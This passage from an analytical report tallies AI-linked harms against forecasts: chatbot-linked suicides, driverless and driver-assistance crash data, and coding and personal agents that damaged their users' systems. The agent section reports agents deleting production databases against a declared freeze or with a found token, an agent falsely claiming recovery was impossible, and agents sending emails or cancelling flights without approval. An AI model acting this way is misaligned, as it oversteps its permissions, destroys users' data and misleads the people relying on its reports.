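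By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about 1,070 extra deaths a year, and a 1% reduction would prevent as many. Either change would be hard to detect in the WHO's global total of suicides, which rose from 703,000 in 2019 to 727,000 in 2021 even though the rate fell slightly. The record of cases also leaves out suicides that chatbots may have helped prevent, because they give families no reason to sue.

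### What chat logs can show

Chat logs are better evidence than most suicide investigators have had. They can show who first mentioned suicide, whether the chatbot followed its maker's rules, and whether it discouraged the user from talking to other people. They can also show changes over time, such as a belief appearing in the chatbot's messages before the user's. If Gavalas had no delusions before he used Gemini and the idea of a captive AI wife came from the chatbot, his father's claim would be much stronger than one about a person who was already planning suicide before using a chatbot.

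But nobody can tell from a log what the user would have done without the chatbot. Lawyers also choose which passages to put in a complaint, and companies choose which ones to quote in reply. A reader of Marcus's essay asked how a chatbot differs from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which allegedly set off a wave of suicides in the 18th century. One difference is that a chatbot responds to each person and can agree with them for months. That makes it a more plausible cause of suicide than a novel, but also a more plausible source of help.

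The Metaculus questions also require an AI malfunction, and it is debatable whether these deaths involve one. ChatGPT is malfunctioning when it encourages suicide, because OpenAI does not want it to do so. But if the families are right that the company knowingly chose emotional intimacy over safety, some of the behaviour they complain about was intended, which could make their cases less likely to count.

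### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial can measure a chatbot's effect, and some results are encouraging. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with mental health problems. About half could use it, and the others had to wait. After four weeks, the symptoms of users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, much more than in the waiting group. However, the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for most users of ChatGPT.

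Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied ordinary chatbot use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the conversation topics, but participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

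The most direct claim of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their reports are the same kind of evidence as the Belgian widow's statement. Both are judgments about what would have happened without the chatbot, made by the person concerned or someone close to them, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other.

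None of these studies could have detected an effect on deaths. A trial would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in a suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000. Only a company with a very large number of users could run such a trial, for example by introducing a new safeguard to some of them first and later using death records to compare the groups.

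Researchers without access to such data have turned to simulations. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes one that used 18 publicly reported cases of chatbots making people's symptoms worse. The researchers had one AI model play a vulnerable user and examined how other models responded. Simulations like this can show which chatbots give dangerous answers, but not how many people act on those answers.

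ChatGPT's answers seem to be improving. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The company measured this reduction itself, and it has not published any measurement of what happened to the users. It has since added short safety summaries, which let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from a user's earlier conversations.

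### How the predictions did

Marcus's prediction of a "death by chatbot" came true within three months if the phrase covers any death that people publicly connect with a chatbot. A commenter on *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a LessWrong discussion, immediately recognised that the case matched the prediction. Nobody can say whether the case qualifies if the phrase covers only deaths that would not have happened without the chatbot, and Marcus thought that causality could not be fully established.

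"May well" is too vague to grade with a Brier score, and the loose version of the prediction was easier to get right than it sounds. Of every 10 million people who regularly use chatbots, about 890 would die by suicide in an average year even if chatbots had no effect, so the main uncertainty was whether a family would find the conversations and tell a journalist. Marcus still deserves credit for realising, before ChatGPT existed, that so many vulnerable people would soon confide in chatbots.

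Gartner's prediction has 26 days left and will probably fail. The known lawsuits over chatbots number in the dozens, far below either 1,000 or 2,000. But nobody publishes a worldwide count of claims that includes cars and medical software, and Gartner has not said whether a claim must reach a court or whether several relatives suing over one death would count separately. Gartner could therefore claim success, and nobody could check.

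### Could the deaths add up to 100?

The widely reported cases add up to 41 deaths by 5 December 2026, if one includes every case in which a chatbot had some alleged role:

| Year of death | Suicides | Killings | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 2026 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 18 |

Fewer suicides linked to chatbots were recorded in 2026, probably more because cases take time to surface than because chatbots became safer. Families often find the conversations months after the death and take even longer to sue. At about 19 deaths a year, the total would reach 100 around the end of 2029. After the Belgian case, Marcus expected perhaps "hundreds or thousands" of further incidents.

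Chatbots could already have caused far more than 100 deaths, or they could have prevented more deaths than they caused. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 0.1%, there would be about 107 extra deaths a year. A smaller effect in either direction would be surprising, given that 1.8 million suicidal people use ChatGPT each week, but there is no good evidence on whether it raises or lowers the suicide rate.

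Most disaster forecasts count only deaths from a single event, so they would exclude these deaths even if someone could prove the cause. The largest event in the table is Tumbler Ridge, with eight deaths. At the world suicide rate, about 880 ChatGPT users would die by suicide in any three days, so the chatbot would have to raise that rate by about 11% to cause 100 more deaths within the three-day limit in Carlini's question. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's question, on 1,000 deaths blamed on an AI system by the end of 2035, fits this kind of harm better because ChatGPT could conceivably be blamed for that many deaths without causing anything that looked like a disaster.

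## Deaths and accidents in automated driving

AI's effect on road deaths is easier to measure than its effect on suicides, because governments have counted road deaths for decades and one company, Waymo, publishes how far its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. The main difficulty is that people use "self-driving" for two very different things.

In *driver assistance*, software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *driverless operation*, the car does all the driving under certain conditions and nobody in it has to supervise. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research group funded by US insurers, uses the industry's scale, on which driver assistance is Level 2 and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away but must take over on request, are very rare. Level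 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not exist yet. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and so is the system Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (FSD), despite the name.

Almost all the deaths that people blame on self-driving cars involved Level 2 systems, which a human driver must supervise. In most of those crashes, both the software and the driver failed, so the deaths might not count toward the Metaculus questions about malfunctions, which exclude failures to monitor an AI properly.

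### Promises and warnings

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the boldest predictions. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. In January 2022 he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla did not achieve full self-driving safer than a human that year. In July 2025 he expected Tesla's robotaxis to be available to about half the US population by the end of the year.

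Robotaxi companies and their admirers were optimistic too. In 2021 General Motors told investors that Cruise, its robotaxi company, could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. eWeek's 2025 article *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo had gone from 10,000 rides a week to 250,000 in two years, and said it would "more than likely" reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate.

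Waymo made a more careful prediction about safety by simulating past fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results implied that Waymo's cars would still be in some fatal crashes, but that other people would start them.

The best-known warnings came from two engineers. Missy Cummings told a US Senate committee in March 2016 that someone would undoubtedly die in a self-driving car and that the only question was when. Philip Koopman worried about how a bad crash would affect the industry. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, he warned that pressure to expand too fast "could generate a bad news story instead of a good one", and gave Cruise as an example of what could go wrong.

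### Deaths with driver assistance

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot was, or might have been, in use. TechSpot's *US investigators link Tesla Autopilot to dozens of deaths* reports that over two dozen were fatal. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* gives a lower number because it counts only deaths in crashes where the regulator saw a pattern of misuse. In many of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer.

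NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger reminders. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another to check whether the recall had worked. NHTSA also criticised the name Autopilot, which "may lead drivers to believe" that the system can do more than it can, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

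NHTSA described these deaths as involving "foreseeable misuse" of Autopilot, which puts blame on the driver for not watching and on Tesla for making that likely. Juries have disagreed about how to divide the blame. In October 2023 a California jury cleared Autopilot of causing a fatal crash in 2019. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for another 2019 crash, in which a driver reaching for his phone killed a young woman. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The 33% figure doesn't establish whether she would have died without Autopilot, because she might have survived if either the driver or the software had behaved differently.

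The number of reported crashes has kept growing. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about a crash if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash injured or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla's highest monthly total so far was in July 2026, with 236 crashes, four of them fatal (Lambert, *Tesla's record month*, 2026).

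Neither figure shows that Tesla's software is more dangerous than other companies' or than human drivers. Tesla owners probably use driver assistance for more miles than anybody else, as Lambert acknowledges, and calculating a crash rate requires reliable mileage data for the same roads and conditions. Tesla also redacts the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, which almost no other carmaker does. Journalists at Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, therefore match the time, place and car model in each report to local news stories.

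Some of the crashes look like software failures. Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) describes one that killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in New Jersey. Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) describes another, in which a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla's data shows that driver assistance was on in both cases, but not whether the driver had overridden it.

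Two other drivers died after their Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes, in Florida and Arizona. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops. The software may have braked for no reason, but it is also designed to stop the car if the driver becomes unresponsive, so a medical emergency is possible. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was on.

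China has had similar deaths. In August 2022 an XPeng car with lane-keeping switched on killed a person standing by a stopped vehicle in Ningbo, and the driver reportedly admitted being distracted. In March 2025 three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui. Xiaomi said driver assistance had been on at 116 km/h and the car warned the driver of an obstacle seconds before the crash. The driver took over but had too little time. The government soon restricted how carmakers could advertise such systems. The government publishes no crash data for automated vehicles, so no reliable total exists for China.

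### Cruise and the driverless record

The crash that did the most damage to the driverless industry happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and nobody died in it. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but ran over her. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver caused the first collision, but the dragging was a clear AI malfunction, and without it her injuries would almost certainly have been less severe.

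California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, accusing the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped operating nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. That spending exceeds the $1 billion figure in several disaster forecasts, but it was the cost of a failed business, not damage from a crash.

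Waymo's cars had been in three fatal crashes by the end of August 2026. Reyes Law, a firm that represents injured people, found no evidence in the records that a Waymo had caused any of the deaths:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding car hit a line of vehicles that included a Waymo stopped at a red light, killing one person. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
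- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the robotaxi turned off the road to park, and another car then struck the motorcyclist.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

An automated summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) nonetheless lists a fatal collision among the harms that Waymo's cars "caused".

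Less serious crashes show the same pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured somebody or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and fault was mixed or unclear in only four. The newsletter's earlier *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covered the previous six months and found that other drivers were mostly or completely to blame for 37 of 41 crashes involving a driving mistake. Waymo's clearest failure was a wheel that fell off. Both reviews relied mainly on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, but Arizona police also found the Waymo not at fault in 87% of 71 crashes, according to Boing Boing (2025).

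Even when a human driver is at fault, though, a crash might not have happened without the automated car. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The people in the truck had only back pain. A human driver made the last mistake, but the crash would not have happened if the Waymo had stayed off the freeway. It could easily have led to the first death that a Waymo helped to cause.

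Regulators have found other dangerous behaviour. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November NHTSA began checking whether an earlier recall had stopped Waymos from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). There were no collisions, so these were near misses at worst.

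Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, is much smaller. Understanding AI found two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August 2025 to March 2026. Tesla also redacts its robotaxi reports, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

### How many deaths would human drivers have caused?

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reported earlier in the year that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million a week it would have added about 90 million by 5 December. US roads have recently had about 1.2 to 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so the same mileage with average human drivers would produce:

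| Period | Driverless miles | Expected deaths | Known deaths in crashes involving a Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 30 June 2026 | 271 million | 2.71 × 1.2 to 1.3 = 3.3 to 3.5 | 2 |
| To 5 December 2026 | About 360 million | 3.6 × 1.2 to 1.3 = 4.3 to 4.7 | 3 |

Waymo seems only slightly safer than human drivers on these numbers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true average were 3.3 to 3.5, two or fewer deaths would occur about a third of the time.

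But the comparison is unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle on the road, whereas the Waymo column counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. US crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. If that applied to fatal crashes, average human drivers covering Waymo's mileage to June would have been in crashes that killed about six people. The right number is probably somewhat lower, because many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle.

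Another approach is to count only the deaths that a driver caused. Waymo is not known to have caused any. If average drivers would have caused 3.3 to 3.5 over the same mileage, an equally safe fleet would have a 3% to 4% chance of causing none. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because pedestrians and cyclists cause some road deaths. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where speeds are higher, while Waymo mostly drives on city streets and sometimes has nobody inside to be hurt. The mileage covers only five metropolitan areas, which don't include Dallas.

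Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, anticipated this uncertainty in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−1.09n / 100 million), which falls to 5% when:

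n = −ln(0.05) × 100 million / 1.09 = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to pass the RAND test. Koopman used the same reasoning with a rounded death rate and got about 300 million miles, which would have taken Waymo more than 20 years at its pace when he was writing. Waymo now drives about 16 times as far each week, so it covered most of that distance in roughly two years. But it didn't pass the RAND test, which counts every death regardless of fault, because its first fatal crash came after only about 50 million miles.

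### Injuries give a clearer answer

Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, than among human drivers. By June 2026 Waymo reported a 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a gap too large for chance alone to plausibly explain.

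IIHS researchers removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the crash reports for 2021 to 2024, leaving 64 driverless Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though there were very few crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. Compared only with recent car models, which have better safety features, the reduction was still 90%, according to Waymo.

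Critics have reasonable objections to these comparisons:

- **Roads.** The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so the results may not carry over to other places.
- **Missing harms.** Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, which excludes the pickup truck that fell off the freeway. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance doesn't appear in the crash data either.
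- **Unreported crashes.** People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% are missing. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in all injury crashes would be about 74%.
- **The average driver.** The human figures include people who are drunk, tired or texting. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

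None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. Waymo makes no such adjustment to its comparison of serious injuries, where the gap is widest. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies road safety, said in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* that Waymo had been the best of the companies at this kind of analysis. The evidence is good, but it covers only Waymo's cars on the streets where they drive. There is no comparable study of Tesla's driver assistance.

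### How the predictions did

| Prediction | Date | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 (Musk) | April 2019 | No |
| Tesla achieves full self-driving safer than a human in 2022 (Musk) | January 2022 | No |
| Tesla robotaxis reach half the US population by the end of 2025 (Musk) | July 2025 | No |
| Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030 (GM) | 2021 | No, since the service has closed |
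| Waymo reaches a million rides a week by early 2026 (eWeek) | 2025 | Probably not |
| Waymo's cars avoid starting fatal crashes (Waymo's simulation) | Before large-scale service | Correct so far |
| Someone will die in a self-driving car (Cummings) | March 2016 | Yes |
| Expanding too fast could produce a bad news story for Waymo (Koopman) | About 2024 | Not on the scale of Cruise |

Musk's predictions were the worst. His word "shocked" probably implies a probability of at least 90%, which would give a Brier score of at least 0.81. Waymo's growth was much closer to what its admirers expected. Koopman estimates five miles a ride, so 4 million miles a week would be at most 800,000 rides, and fewer after subtracting the miles driven without passengers. Waymo had opened its service to the public in more than ten cities by July 2026.

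Optimists were therefore wrong about how quickly automated driving would develop but, at least for Waymo, right about its safety. Cummings's prediction came true within two months, when a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016, although Autopilot was a driver-assistance system. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe. But Cummings did not predict how many people would die, and at least one death was almost inevitable once enough people used the technology.

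The warning about public reaction was more informative. Cruise's poor handling of one injury ended a business that GM had expected to earn billions. Waymo's business has survived three fatal crashes, probably because other people started them and nobody has accused the company of hiding evidence.

### Why these deaths do not reach a disaster threshold

At the July 2026 rate of four fatal crashes a month, Tesla's driver assistance would be involved in 100 fatal crashes in just over two years. These crashes would not count toward any forecast that requires 100 deaths in a single event. Ordinary road deaths in the US would not meet that requirement either, because although about 40,000 people die each year, or 110 a day, they almost always die one or two at a time.

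Counting cumulative deaths creates the opposite problem. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If robotaxis drove all of those miles and reduced deaths by 95%, the same reduction Waymo has achieved in serious crashes, about 2,000 people would still die each year. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's question about 1,000 deaths could then resolve yes within six months, even though robotaxis would be saving 38,000 lives a year.

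Separate crashes could hardly kill 100 people within the three days that Carlini's question allows. Waymo drives about 1.7 million miles in three days, and average human drivers would kill about 0.02 people over that distance. Waymo's cars would have to be nearly 5,000 times as deadly as those drivers to kill 100.

A disaster on that scale would need many cars to fail at once, which is possible because a fleet shares the same software. In April 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted. The Wuhan failure is the closest automated driving has come to the kind of event most disaster forecasts describe, but a larger fleet would have to fail at much higher speeds to kill 100 people.

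## Coding and computer-use agents that damaged their users' systems

An *AI agent* is an AI system that works toward a goal by taking many actions on a computer, with little or no human input on each one. Programmers use agents to write and run code, and by 2026 other people were using them to send emails, book travel and sell things. Some agents have destroyed data, spent money or acted against their users' wishes while doing a legitimate task. These accidents are closer to what the Metaculus malfunction questions describe than cyberattacks are, because nobody wanted the damage.

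### What forecasters expected

Auto-GPT, a free program that used GPT-4 to plan and carry out a series of tasks, was among the first agents to attract wide attention when it appeared in spring 2023. Its documentation warned that if users let it run without approving each step, it might do things they would not normally authorise. This warning describes the later accidents well, but it gave no date or probability.

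*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was more specific. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, that social media would be full of funny stories about tasks they had bungled, and that many companies would use them anyway. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged this "broadly accurate" but said coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. That grade seems fair, although forecasters who grade themselves have a reason to be generous.

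The scenario was less accurate elsewhere. AI Futures found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die would no longer happen in real use. AI Futures names the chatbot Grok's "MechaHitler" episode in 2025 as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted it.

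In *Predictions 2026*, the research company Forrester predicted that an agentic AI deployment would "cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals" that year. It expected such breaches to result from a cascade of failures and warned against blaming one employee. Knowles (2025) reported the prediction on 2 October 2025 in *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026*. The credit-data company Experian predicted that in 2026 AI agents "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches", according to Carrier Management (2026), but it mainly meant attacks by hackers' agents on their victims' agents.

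### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an agent made by Replit. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent told him that recovery was impossible, but he got the data back with Replit's rollback function.

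Fortune (2025) reported the agent's explanation that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. The explanation is weak evidence about what went wrong, because a language model generates an account of its own mistake the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund, as NDTV reported. The model had ignored the freeze and given false advice about recovery. But Replit had also used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. Replit soon separated the two. If it had done so earlier, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. The OECD's machine-written entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), wrongly describes the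 loss as permanent.

### PocketOS

The best-documented case of 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds.

During a routine task, the agent found an *API token*, a string that works like a password for programs, on the user's computer. It used the token to send a single deletion command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains. Its founder wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company would never have stored the token there if anyone had known it could delete live data.

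Railway accepts part of the blame in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway had made this the easiest kind to create. Anyone who deleted the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands.

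The deletion also seemed to have destroyed the backups, which Railway kept in the same storage volume, and the founder's most recent other copy was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway then recovered all the data. PocketOS may have been lucky or benefited from the publicity. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer that a deletion by the same command on 13 April was permanent.

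In an unconfirmed report, a third customer said that Railway's own agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of production backups after a request to analyse a connection error (johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). Abdelwahab writes that the agent shows users destructive changes to review before it makes them, so the customer may have approved the deletion without understanding it.

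### Amazon's outages

In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage of Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. Amazon blamed user error, not AI, saying that somebody had misconfigured an engineer's access. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

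Both accounts of the outage can be true. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's article, reports that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody else had to approve the changes. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, and so would a better decision by the agent. Amazon is right that the same misconfiguration could have let other tools cause damage, but most tools delete an environment only when someone tells them to.

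Employees also described a second outage, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but GeekWire notes that the Financial Times reported Amazon had acknowledged a second event. Amazon had told the newspaper that no "customer facing AWS service" was affected, so Amazon and the Financial Times may disagree only about whether an internal outage counts.

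In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a six-hour failure that blocked checkout for millions of customers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document mentioned AI-assisted changes, but someone removed that mention before staff met to discuss the outages.

Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This may be the disruption of 2 March, which NDTV says Amazon's Q tool partly triggered. Customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the site had about 1.6 million errors and lost 120,000 orders. Even if the tool gave the advice, the disruption might have happened without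 it, because an engineer who read the old wiki directly could have made the same mistake.

### Other deletions and personal agents

A few days after Lemkin's posts about Replit, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out (Vanlightly). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the lost data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted his files in September.

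It is unclear whether an AI agent was involved in one of the most expensive deletions. In October 2026 a Swedish production company lost the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the company had given an AI agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a backup that did not work, and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, notes that this does not rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season.

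The reported accidents with personal agents are smaller, and most of the evidence is users' complaints. Instinct, an invitation-only assistant, emailed someone without its user's approval (The AI Downside, *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved*, 2026). It also cancelled a flight and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee, according to *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026). Meta's Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without telling the seller (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026). Nobody seems to have been hurt, but sending a stranger to someone's home could end much worse.

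### Why most losses were small

An agent's mistake usually causes a permanent loss only if the agent's permissions allow the damage, no person stops it in time, and there is no usable backup. If each of these three protections failed independently one time in ten, only one destructive mistake in 1,000 would cause a permanent loss. The true share is probably higher because the protections can fail together. At PocketOS, for example, the same token gave access to the live data and the backups.

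Limits on agents' permissions will probably weaken most as agents spread, because agents need access to be useful. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* makes this point about personal agents. A company can restrict a coding agent to a test database, but a personal agent that cannot read email or spend money is of little use.

Human oversight is also becoming less effective. Nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds, so people have to catch the mistake when the agent asks for approval. Kiro asks by default, but someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and many people use agents so that they don't have to supervise the work.

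Backups that an agent cannot reach protect data no matter how capable the agent is. But they cannot reverse actions such as sending an email or revealing an address to a stranger, so wider use of personal agents may produce more accidents that are individually minor but impossible to undo.

Most of these accidents also affected one customer at a time. Agents that share a model do different tasks in different places, so their mistakes rarely coincide. A very large loss would be more likely if an agent had broad access to something that thousands of companies depend on. The Kiro outage came closest to this, since it happened inside the world's largest cloud provider, but it stopped only a tool for viewing bills.

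### How often agents fail

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often agents destroy data, per task or per user. The largest count comes from Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and found 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents harmed organisations with no attacker involved. That is about six a month worldwide. According to NHI Mgmt Group, Cyera attributed 59 incidents to poor access controls, agents getting around safeguards, or agents gaining extra permissions.

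A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance suggests problems are far more common. Of the organisations surveyed, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% said they had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. But an "incident" need not have caused damage. Zenity, which commissioned the survey, and Cyera both sell security products, so they benefit if customers are worried.

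Even a very low failure rate would matter to heavy users. Suppose an agent destroys something important in one task out of 100,000:

- A programmer who gives it 20 tasks on each of 250 working days: 5,000 / 100,000 = about a 5% chance of an accident each year
- A million such programmers: about 50,000 accidents a year

Cyera found 188 cases in almost three years, probably both because the true rate is much lower and because most accidents never become public. A programmer who restores a backup in ten minutes has little reason to tell a journalist. A developer would need about 300,000 tasks without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. Large AI companies must have logs of many more tasks than that, and could publish the rate.

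### The largest loss and the forecasts

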